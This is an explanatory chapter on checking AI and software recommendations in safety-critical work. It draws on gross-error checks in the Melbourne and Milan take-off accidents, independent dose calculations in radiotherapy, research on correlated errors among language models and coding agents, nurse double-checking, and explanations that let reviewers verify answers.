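Once the inputs and range seem sound, the reviewer can check whether the answer is roughly the right size by comparing it with a rough estimate or a limit. This is called a gross-error check. It is meant to catch only large mistakes, and aviation has long relied on it. The cases below involve conventional software, but the pilots were in much the same position as someone reviewing AI advice, because a computer gave them figures they had no time to work out by hand.

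On 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 left Melbourne for Dubai with 257 passengers and 18 crew. Before departure, the pilots used a laptop to calculate the engine thrust and the speed at which to raise the nose. The first officer meant to enter a take-off weight of 362.9 tonnes but typed 262.9, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) accident report, *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011). The laptop produced figures that were right for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. It gave a speed of 145 knots for raising the nose, when the correct speed was 161, according to Lacagnina (2012), in *Absence of Reasonableness*. The thrust setting was also too low. The tail struck the runway, and the aircraft ran off the end and hit a light and several antennas before it climbed away. The accident injured nobody but seriously damaged the aircraft.

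The airline's procedure included a gross-error check that should have exposed the mistake. It used the green dot speed, a characteristic speed that depends mainly on the aircraft's weight. The laptop calculated this speed from the weight the first officer had typed, and the aircraft's flight management system calculated it from the correct weight. If the two figures differed by 3 knots or more, the pilots had to stop and find out why. The laptop's figure was 225 knots and the aircraft's was 265. When the first officer read out "265", the captain hesitated and then said "yes".

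The investigators thought the captain may have compared only the last digits of the two speeds, which were both 5, because the speeds normally agreed to within 2 knots. The captain may also have relied on memory, since the flight plan had no set place to write the laptop's figure. A check that compares two numbers works better if they are side by side, and better still if software does the subtraction.

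The crew noticed two other discrepancies but did not trace either to its source. While reading the weights aloud, the first officer read the figure of 262.9 on the flight plan first as "326.9" and then as "362.9". Believing this was just a copying slip, the officer changed the written 2 to a 3 and did not go back to the laptop. The first officer had also thought that one of the laptop's thrust settings, an assumed air temperature of 74°C, "looked high", but other tasks intervened and the officer expected later checks to catch any error. The correct value was 43°C.

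Knowing which figures were normal gave the pilots little protection. In the previous two months they had flown several types of aircraft with take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, so 262.9 tonnes was an ordinary figure. Both pilots said take-off figures had become "just numbers" to them. To see the problem, they would have needed an estimate for this particular flight.

### How common such errors are

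The Bureau had already reviewed similar events in *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* (ATSB, 2011), which covers 31 occurrences between January 1989 and June 2009, 20 of them outside Australia. Sixteen of these 20 involved a wrong weight. In 11 of the 20, the crew or ground staff used the wrong figure altogether, such as the weight without fuel or the weight from the previous flight, rather than mistyping the right one. Eleven of the 20 ended in a tail strike. The worst was the crash of a Boeing 747 freighter at Halifax, Canada, in 2004, which killed all seven crew.

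Checks probably catch most errors, but a collection of accidents cannot show how many, because it includes only the errors that got past every check. In a survey for the French study that SKYbrary summarises, half the crews who responded at one airline had experienced errors in take-off settings. The study concluded that standard procedures or personal methods such as mental arithmetic usually expose these errors. The safeguard pilots mentioned most often was knowing roughly how large each figure should be. Serious errors still get through, and one preceded a take-off accident at Milan in 2024.

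### What a rough estimate can and cannot catch

The ATSB review repeats the French study's example of a pilot's mental sum. An empty Boeing 747 weighs about 190 tonnes, the load about 45 tonnes and the fuel about 115 tonnes, so the take-off weight should be about 350 tonnes. If the pilot knows each figure to within 5 tonnes, the estimate can be wrong by up to 15 tonnes, and the pilot should investigate if the weight in the computer differs from it by more than that. The table shows how this check would work, with the estimate exactly right in every row except the last.

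| Weight in the computer | What went wrong | Difference from the estimate | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tonnes | The pilot typed 2 for 3 | 100 tonnes | Yes |
| 235 tonnes | The pilot entered the weight without fuel | 115 tonnes | Yes |
| 305 tonnes | The pilot swapped two digits | 45 tonnes | Yes |
| 340 tonnes | The pilot typed 4 for 5 | 10 tonnes | No |
| 350 tonnes | The load sheet omits 20 tonnes of cargo | 0 tonnes | No |

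The estimate may be 15 tonnes out in the same direction as the mistake, so the check is certain to catch only errors of more than 30 tonnes. In general, if the estimate can be wrong by *u* and the reviewer investigates differences larger than *t*, the check is certain to catch errors larger than *t* + *u*. Lowering *t* catches smaller errors but also flags correct answers whenever the estimate is out by more than *t*. A better estimate is the only way to catch smaller errors without more false alarms.

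The aircraft weighs 370 tonnes, but the pilot and the person who entered the data into the computer took the load from the same sheet and reached the same wrong total. Better arithmetic by the pilot would not reveal the missing cargo.

Errors too small for a rough estimate to catch can still be dangerous. At Östersund in Sweden in 2007, the crew of an MD-83 airliner left some bags out of the weight calculation and ignored a tailwind when working out the maximum permitted weight. The aircraft weighed roughly 70 tonnes, about 3 tonnes too much for the conditions, and it struck the approach lights as it took off. The excess was about 4% of the total, and few people could estimate an aircraft's weight that closely in their head.

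### Comparing with similar past cases

An operator who has no quick way to estimate the answer can compare it with past cases instead, but these must closely resemble the present one. The Emirates crew's memory of two months of mixed flying was too broad a comparison to help. The average for the same aircraft on the same route would have been much narrower. After a Boeing 767 struck its tail at Copenhagen in 1999, the airline changed its software to warn the crew if the weight differed by more than 8 tonnes from the normal average for the route. The physicist could similarly compare the bladder dose with those in her department's last fifty plans for the same prescription.

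This method's weakness is that unusual cases are often correct. A patient whose bladder lies very close to the target may need a plan that looks unusual compared with the other fifty. Boeing raised a similar concern when investigators in New Zealand proposed that its flight computers flag any take-off speed that differed noticeably from the computer's own calculation. Boeing said that crews' calculations took more factors into account, so their speeds would sometimes differ for good reasons, and crews might start ignoring a warning that was often false. It also pointed out that if the crew had entered the wrong weight into the flight computer, the computer would calculate the wrong speeds and might flag a correct entry.

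### Limits and hard rules

A hard rule is a condition that no acceptable recommendation may break. For example, an aircraft must not exceed its maximum take-off weight, and a patient must not receive a drug on their allergy list. Unlike a comparison with past cases, a correctly written rule should produce no false alarms if its inputs are right. It will still miss any error that stays within the limit, as the erroneous weight of 262.9 tonnes did at Melbourne.

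AI systems can break simple rules even when their advice sounds sensible. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) tested this on investment advice, which is not safety-critical but has rules that a computer can check exactly. One rule concerned a fee of $2.50 for each $1,000 or part of $1,000. An investor with $900 pays one fee for a single order but two fees for two orders of $450, so advice to split the money needlessly breaks the rule. The researchers gave 24 deliberately difficult scenarios to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two language models that newer ones have since overtaken. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 gave valid advice in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 53%. GPT-5.5's invalid runs were all arithmetic failures, while Opus 4.8 often gave no amounts.

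Stating the rules in words made almost no difference, but validity rose to 100% and 99% when the researchers supplied the results of the arithmetic. This suggests using ordinary software for the calculations that a hard rule depends on, both when the system prepares its recommendation and when someone reviews it.

A recommendation can closely match a trusted answer and still break a rule, so comparing the two does not replace checking the rules. Barbieri and colleagues also built an artificial adviser that chose nearly the same investments as their reference method, with an average overlap of 94%. It broke a rule in 42% of its runs, usually because it picked the right investments but divided the money badly. A medical equivalent would be recommending the right drug at a dose above the permitted maximum.

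### The second dose calculation

Radiotherapy departments use a more precise version of the rough estimate. After the planning system calculates the dose, a separate, usually simpler program recalculates it from the plan's machine settings. In its guidelines for treatments that vary the shape or intensity of the beam, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2021) describes independent dose verification as a mainstay of quality assurance. These programs are conventional software and can check an AI system's plan in the same way as a person's.

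The simplest form of the calculation gives the dose at one point in the body. The program multiplies the number of monitor units, the machine's measure of how much radiation it emits, by the dose that one unit delivers under standard conditions. It then corrects for beam size, tissue depth and distance from the machine. When the beam changes shape during treatment, the program adds up the contributions of many small segments.

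The physicist looks at the percentage difference between the two doses. Departments commonly set a tolerance of about 3% to 5%, and may allow more where lung tissue or metal makes the simpler method less accurate. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the prescription is 60 gray in 20 sessions, or 3 gray a session. If the planning system gives 3.00 gray and the second program gives 2.94, the difference is about 2% and the plan passes. If the second program gives 2.70, the difference is about 11%. The physicist does not yet know which program is wrong, and must find the cause before the patient receives any treatment.

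Suppose someone typed 66 gray instead of 60, as in some of the plans that Court and colleagues prepared. The planning system designs a treatment of 3.30 gray a session, and the second program, working from the same machine settings, also calculates 3.30. The doses match, although the patient would receive 10% too much. The doses would also match if a margin were wrong, because the second program calculates the dose that the beams deliver and has no information about where the edge of the target should be.

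## Comparing with independent sources and second opinions

A second source that agrees with the AI's recommendation is good evidence for it only if the source is independent, meaning that its errors do not share a cause with the recommendation's. Otherwise, the same mistake could appear in both.

A source that is independent enough to catch one kind of mistake may miss another. The second dose calculation, for example, can expose an error in the planning system's dose but not a mistyped prescription. Before relying on a comparison, the physicist can ask what single mistake would make both answers wrong.

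### How two sources come to share an error

Two sources that use the same inputs will share any fault in those inputs. If a grid controller compares two programs that read the same broken sensor, their agreement is not evidence that the sensor works. Shared inputs are usually the easiest cause of shared errors to find, because the controller can ask where each program gets its data.

AI systems can also share errors through their training data. Suppose two companies use the same public archive of scans to train software that outlines tumours, and the doctors who prepared the archive tended to draw the outlines too small. Both products will probably do the same, even though the companies never worked together. A hospital may have no way to discover this if the companies do not disclose their data.

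Two programs that share a method can make the same error even when their inputs are correct and neither was trained on data. For example, two dose programs may use the same approximation for how radiation scatters in lung tissue, and so calculate the same wrong dose. The programs that departments use for second calculations often work differently from the planning system, which makes the comparison useful.

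Finally, a person who has heard the first answer is no longer fully independent of it. If the physicist shows a colleague the plan and says it looks fine, the colleague starts from that conclusion. The same happens with software. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the language model repeated diagnoses that doctors had pasted into it.

### The take-off at Milan

On 9 July 2024, a LATAM Boeing 777 with 398 people on board struck its tail on the runway while taking off from Milan Malpensa for São Paulo. The software involved was conventional, not AI. Italy's air accident investigation agency, ANSV, used the voice recorder to reconstruct what happened in the cockpit. Its *Final Report Accident Boeing B777-300ER, registration marks PT-MUG* (2026) shows how two calculations stopped being independent.

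Three captains were in the cockpit: an instructor, one training on the 777, and one who would relieve them during the flight. About ten minutes before leaving the gate, they received the load sheet, which gives the final weights. The instructor correctly read out the weight of the aircraft without fuel, 219,460 kg. The pilots entered it in the flight computer, which added the fuel in the tanks to get the correct total of about 329 tonnes.

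The pilots then had to calculate the take-off speeds and engine thrust on two tablets that had no connection to the flight computer. The airline's general manual required each pilot to do this individually. Instead, the instructor looked at the total on the flight computer, subtracted in his head the fuel they would burn while taxiing, and said the result aloud as 228.8 tonnes. The figure on the load sheet was 328.4 tonnes. Both pilots entered 228.8, and both tablets produced the same results. The speed for raising the nose was 149 knots, when the aircraft needed 181, and the thrust was too low.

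The pilots compared the results on the two tablets and found that they matched. They did not compare the weight they had entered with the load sheet or the flight computer. ANSV concluded that dictating the figure had turned a procedure with two calculations into a "single point of failure". One line of arithmetic from the load sheet would have exposed the error:

219,460 kg (aircraft and load) + 108,965 kg (fuel at take-off) = 328,425 kg

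Working backwards from the take-off weight would also have exposed the error. A weight of 228.8 tonnes would have left only about 9 tonnes for fuel, but the crew had just loaded more than 109 tonnes for the flight to Brazil.

### What the crew did with the warning

The flight computer was an independent source for this error because it held the correct weight. It normally calculates its own take-off speeds, which the pilots can compare with the ones from the tablets. But the crew had given it the thrust setting for a much lighter aircraft, and at that thrust it could find no valid way for a 329-tonne aircraft to take off from that runway. It therefore left its speeds blank and displayed the message "V-SPEEDS UNAVAILABLE".

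At 11:00:31 the instructor read the message aloud and said he did not understand why it had appeared. Twelve seconds later the third pilot suggested checking that the switch for displaying the speeds was on, and it already was. At 11:01:03 the instructor said to proceed. The crew had tested one harmless explanation for the warning, found it was wrong, and carried on without another.

The aircraft's manual prohibited take-off with this message showing. However, that passage was mainly about lightly loaded aircraft at full thrust, and it listed changing the flaps, reducing the thrust or adding weight as remedies, but not checking the data. Other 777 crews had missed or misunderstood the same message in 2013, 2015 and 2017, so better wording might have helped more than a more attentive crew.

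The blank speeds also removed a safeguard. The flight computer usually warns pilots who enter a speed below its calculated minimum, but here it had no minimum to compare with, so it accepted 149 knots. A comparison that fails to run can look much like one that found nothing wrong, so a reviewer should treat a missing result as an unfinished check.

The trainee had a vague feeling that the speeds were strange. An earlier calculation had given much higher ones, but the tablet had overwritten it, so he had no record to show. He was also new to the 777, and his instructor was dictating the figures. ANSV thought this difference in authority may have discouraged him from pursuing the doubt.

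The tail gouged the runway for 723 metres, and the aircraft left the ground about 800 metres before the runway ended. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was out of service for seven months. The crew of a 777 freighter had made a very similar 100-tonne error in Paris in 2015, and the French investigators had warned that saying a figure aloud can undermine a double calculation. After the Milan accident, LATAM prohibited pilots from giving each other the data for this calculation, so each must now read it from the official document. That should stop a spoken error from spreading, though both pilots will still copy any error in the document.

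### What agreement is worth

The value of agreement between two sources depends heavily on how correlated their errors are. Suppose two sources answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 5% of the time. The correlation between their errors is 0 if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions.

To work out the effect, score each source 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The average score is *p* = 0.05 and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.0475. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both are wrong minus *p*². It also equals the correlation *ρ* multiplied by the variance, because the two variances are the same. Therefore:

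chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If the errors are independent, this probability is 0.0025. If their correlation is 0.4, it is 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.0475 = 0.0215. The other probabilities follow by subtraction, and the table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources wrong | 25 | 215 |
| Only the first wrong | 475 | 285 |
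| Only the second wrong | 475 | 285 |
| Both sources right | 9,025 | 9,215 |
| Sources agree | 9,050 | 9,430 |
| Chance that both are wrong when they agree | 25 ÷ 9,050 = 0.3% | 215 ÷ 9,430 = 2.3% |

Before the comparison, the chance that the first source was wrong was 5%. Agreement with an independent source divides that chance by about 18, while agreement with the correlated source only roughly halves it. A reviewer who flags every disagreement catches 95% of the first source's errors (475 of 500) with the independent source and 57% with the correlated source.

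The correlated pair also disagrees less often, in 570 cases instead of 950, so a department that judged second sources by how rarely they disagreed with the first would choose the worse one.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two wrong sources may give different answers, which reveals that at least one is wrong. Two tablets that both showed a wrong speed would still have alerted the Milan crew if the speeds had differed. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence than it would be with only two possible answers, unless something causes both sources to make the same mistake.

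### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. The system would run them side by side and use the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

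The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested thoroughly. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight versions failed.

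Copying does not seem to explain this, since versions from different universities shared faults. Some parts of the problem were harder, and people got them wrong in similar ways. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees or if the angle at an end point is zero, and more than one programmer covered only one of these cases. About half of the faults appeared in two or more versions, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

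Knight and Leveson concluded that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failure predicts, but not that they are useless. Proving that a particular system's versions fail independently may be impossible in practice. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

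*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake, which appeared across different tools and all three languages. They found the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which is sometimes smaller.

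Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. When two programs in a group had the same fault, the wrong answer won the vote, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

### Language models with the same mistakes

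A hospital or an airline can now get a second opinion from another company's language model in seconds, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the second model will often repeat the first one's mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A better second model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be the same as the first model's.

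The correlation of 0.4 in the arithmetic above is realistic for leading models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an average of 0.46 among 15 models on a mix of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Pairs from different companies were only slightly less correlated than pairs from the same company. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

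Adding more models does not remove the errors that all of them share. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. This was about two and a half times as many as Chen had expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number, and newer models would probably solve some of those problems, but a reviewer who knows only how often pairs of models fail together could badly underestimate how often a whole panel fails together.

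A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so when a single model disagrees with the rest, it may be more useful for a reviewer to treat that as a reason to look further than as a losing vote. But with 15 models, one will also disagree with a great many correct answers.

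Choosing a second model from a different family may do little to reduce how often both models accept the same false claim. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false claims, estimating each model's verdict from its internal activity. The error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. How often both models are wrong depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation, so a second model's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its errors being less correlated with the first's.

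The correlation also varies greatly between tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts, the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model correlated at 0.74. The two studies measured different things, and surprising events will make forecasters of any kind wrong at the same time. Still, a department cannot assume that two models that differed on someone else's test will differ on its own cases. It needs to test both on cases whose answers it knows and count how often they are both wrong on the same case.

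### Choosing what to compare with

The physicist could check her plan against a record, a physical calculation, another AI system's review or a colleague's opinion. Nobody has tested all four on the same plans, but each one's method indicates which errors it could expose.

| Error in the plan | Original record | Separate dose calculation | Review by a second AI system | Review by a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
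| Someone typed 66 gray for 60 | Yes | No | Only if it receives the signed prescription | Yes, if the colleague reads the signed prescription |
| The planning system miscalculated the dose | No | Yes, if the error exceeds the tolerance | Only if it calculates the dose differently | Only if the error is very large |
| The outline misses part of the tumour | Rarely | No | Perhaps, unless it learned from similar outlines | Perhaps, if the colleague examines the scan first |

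No single comparison in the table catches every type of error, so two quick comparisons with different weaknesses are usually better than two of the same kind. The physicist would gain more by reading the signed prescription than by running a third dose program.

A new measurement of the real object is often the most independent source available, because the reasoning behind the recommendation cannot affect it. An onboard weighing system would have revealed the Milan error, and it would also reveal cargo missing from the load sheet. ANSV listed the lack of such a system among the factors in the accident, though no regulation required one. A record is weaker evidence than a measurement because someone may have written it down wrong, but it is usually quicker to consult.

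Several readings from one sensor system may share a single fault. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for the satellites that watched for American missile launches. The system, which was not AI, reported one launch and then four more. Petrov had only minutes and no means of repeating the satellites' analysis. But he knew that the system was new, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, so he correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

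The same reflection could produce all five reported launches, so five were not necessarily much stronger evidence than one. Petrov's expectation about how a war would begin was independent of the satellites, because sunlight on clouds could not have influenced it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, but it could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm in the first minutes. Petrov later said he had not been certain. His judgement would have failed against a small attack, and a single success does not show how reliable such judgements are.

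A physics-based model calculates from physical laws, so it has no training data in common with an AI system, and it can be accurate enough to catch errors that a rough estimate would miss. With the correct weight and a suitable thrust setting, the 777's flight computer would have shown a speed of about 181 knots for raising the nose, compared with 149 knots on the tablets. The weakness of a physics-based model is that someone may copy its inputs from the system it is meant to check.

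The European aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed a check that depends less on what pilots enter. New designs of large aircraft would need systems that warn of wrong take-off settings, and the largest would also have to monitor performance during the take-off run. Newly built aircraft of existing designs would need such systems from about 2033. Aircraft already in service would be exempt, and ANSV points out that these are the most exposed to the risk.

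**A second AI model** is fast and cheap, and it can review almost anything, including text and images for which no physical calculation exists. Its main drawback is that it shares some of the first model's errors. Asking the same model again is a weaker check because its errors tend to overlap more. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors in rough numerical estimates correlated at about 0.91 between two answers from one model and 0.59 between different models.

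A less accurate source can be the better check if its errors are independent of the recommendation's. Suppose the recommendation is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer can compare it with either the correlated model in the table of 10,000 cases or a crude independent test that is wrong 20% of the time. If the crude test agrees with the recommendation, the chance of error is 1.3% (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, divided by an agreement rate of 0.77), compared with 2.3% if the model agrees. The crude test also catches 80% of errors, while the model catches 57%. But it flags 20% of correct recommendations, compared with 3% for the model. The crude test is therefore better where a missed error could be fatal and a flag takes a few minutes to resolve, and the model may be better where every flag delays an urgent treatment.

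### A second person

A colleague can notice things that nobody thought to build into a test and ask questions about the patient. Hospitals have long relied on a colleague's check when giving medicines, and many require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. However, the evidence that this prevents errors is limited.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking. The rate was about 29% lower with double-checking, but the researchers who measured it doubted that a difference of less than one error per 1,000 medicines mattered clinically. According to the review *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, a hospital there that went from two checkers to one recorded four errors in seven months, compared with five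 in the same months of the previous year. These numbers are far too small to show that one checker is as safe as two, especially as they include only the errors that staff reported.

A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies it compared had not defined independent checking or measured whether nurses did it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* concludes more strongly, from a review by Koyama and colleagues, that double-checking as nurses carry it out is not effective, though it adds that vague definitions and poor reporting may explain the result. The research is therefore a poor test of truly independent checking, but it gives fairly good reason to doubt that merely requiring two signatures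 reduces errors.

Nurses' double-checking practices vary a great deal. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, distinguishes independent verification from "primed" confirmation. In an independent check, the second nurse might read the doctor's order and calculate the dose before looking at the syringe. In a primed check, the first nurse might say "five milligrams, all right?" and the second would look at the syringe expecting to see five. Both kinds of check leave the same two signatures in the record. The pilots at Milan did the equivalent of a primed check, and they were at a further disadvantage because each had a tablet displaying a precise and apparently separate result.

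Staff may also leave out most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors prepared an opioid, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. The most common item was the dose, which 48% checked. According to the review of nurses' adherence, reasons for skipping checks include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. A second checker can also make the first less careful, since each may assume that the other will find any mistake.

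A second opinion on an AI recommendation is open to all of these problems, and to the further one that both people may have seen the same persuasive output. A department can reduce the risk by controlling what the second person receives:

1. The colleague gets the original evidence and a specific question, such as "What dose did the doctor prescribe, and to which side?" The colleague does not get the recommendation or the first reviewer's opinion.
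2. The colleague writes down an answer before the two compare notes.
3. They compare the inputs as well as the results, so that a matching answer from the same wrong figure does not pass.
4. The junior person speaks first, because a trainee may find it hard to contradict an instructor who has already given an answer.

None of the medication studies tested this exact procedure, and it takes the time of a second skilled person. A hospital without enough staff time to do it for every recommendation would do better to reserve it for the few most dangerous ones than to ask for a quick second signature on all of them.

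## Asking for evidence that can be checked

Many departments don't have time to involve a second colleague, but a reviewer can quickly ask the AI system itself to support its recommendation. Suppose the physicist asks why the plan has no beam from the patient's right. The system might reply that it gave a lot of weight to the position of the bowel. She can't tell whether this explanation of how it reached its answer is true, or whether that weight was sensible. The system might instead reply that a beam from the right would raise the dose to the bowel above its limit. She can test this by adding the beam and having the dose program recalculate. This second reply is evidence about the plan, and it is useful however the system reached its answer.

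According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the most capable language models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps, so a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

The written steps can still be useful if they contain claims the reviewer can check. If one step is that a patient's potassium rose overnight, the doctor can look up the result. It then makes no difference whether the system relied on the potassium level or added it afterwards to justify its answer.

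### Why most explanations do not help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. In its main example, an AI system has to say whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the system answers only "yes", a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall, and needs to solve the maze only if it does.

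This check can confirm that the maze has a path, but not that it has none. A line that crosses a wall shows that the system's path is wrong, but the maze may have another path that works. If the system answers "no", it has no path to draw and would have to support that answer differently, for example by tracing an unbroken wall that cuts the exit off from the entrance.

Fok and Weld listed 29 comparisons from 25 papers in which people made decisions with the help of AI explanations. They looked for complementary performance, where the person and the system together do better than either alone.

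| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Comparisons | Comparisons with complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

Most of the 24 unhelpful explanations showed which words or facts had influenced the system most. In the three exceptions, people also achieved complementary performance when they saw only the recommendation and the system's confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

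The split is very clean, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, when the results were already public. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other questions with known answers, not safety-critical decisions. The table is therefore good evidence that a list of influential factors rarely helps, but weaker evidence that verification caused the five successes.

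The same type of explanation can be enough to check one answer but useless for checking another. Suppose a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But suppose the system labels a film review as positive and highlights the opening, where the critic praises the special effects. The critic ends by calling the film terrible, which the reader can discover only by reading the whole review.

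### Tasks that allow only part of a check

Fok and Weld accept that many important recommendations cannot come with evidence of this kind, including those for most medical tasks and predictions of human behaviour. A forecast depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so nothing available when it is made can confirm it. If a system puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 30% and the patient stays well, the forecast may still have been right. A doctor can check the blood pressure and test results that went into the forecast, and can ask how many earlier patients with a score of 30% developed sepsis. That rate indicates how far to trust the system's scores in general, but not whether the system has missed something about this patient.

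Evidence can also be more or less checkable. Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of the path through a maze would still help, because the person would have little left to solve. They expect a single path to help much less if the person needs to know which of three exits is nearest. In that case, they suggest that the system draw the shortest path to each exit, but the person would still have to trust that no shorter path exists.

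An explanation that can't confirm a recommendation may still help an operator spot a bad one. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to doubt it. Fok and Weld give two reasons why spotting bad explanations seldom improves decisions. A system often makes a wrong recommendation for a plausible reason. It may also reach the right answer for a bad reason, so a radiologist who rejects the diagnosis because of the stray highlight may miss a real cancer. An absurd explanation is therefore a reason to examine the case more closely, but it isn't enough to justify overriding the recommendation.

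The benefit of a check depends on what the reviewer can do after it fails. Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether the system is right, accepts its correct answers and works out the rest alone. If the system is right in a share *a* of cases and the reviewer in a share *h* of the remaining ones, their joint accuracy is:

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

Fok and Weld give the example of a system that is right only 10% of the time. With its help, a person who is right 80% of the time reaches 82% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80), and a person who is right half the time reaches 55%.

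If an operator cannot solve the problem at all, *h* is zero and the joint accuracy is no higher than the system's own, so the check has achieved nothing by Fok and Weld's standard. With the check, however, the operator refuses every wrong recommendation instead of acting on it, and in safety-critical work that may be the main reason for having a reviewer.

### People check more when checking is cheap

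Fok and Weld's list of five successes includes a set of maze experiments that Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. If checking takes about as much effort as solving the problem, many people will accept the answer unchecked.

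The five experiments had 731 participants in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system named the right one 80% of the time. When the system was wrong, the path it drew went through a wall. The researchers measured how often participants accepted the wrong answers.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, drawing the path made no clear difference to how many wrong answers participants accepted. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which were hard to solve unaided, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the path. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") did not help at any size, presumably because following dozens of written directions is nearly as tiring as solving the maze. In another experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct answer than when they earned one cent.

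In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. That is a very small sample. Also, software that can colour an illegal path can already detect that it is illegal, so a real system should block the recommendation rather than rely on someone noticing the colour.

The participants were online workers, and every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A professional has more at stake, and the errors are usually harder to spot. Still, the results suggest that a department should compare how long a check takes with how long the task takes, and put the evidence where the reviewer is already looking. A dose limit printed beside the calculated dose is easier to use than a reference to page 40 of a protocol.

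### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The studies on Fok and Weld's list date from 2023 or earlier, and few of them used a system that could write a detailed argument for each case. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such arguments on 101 American radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw the output of GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats.

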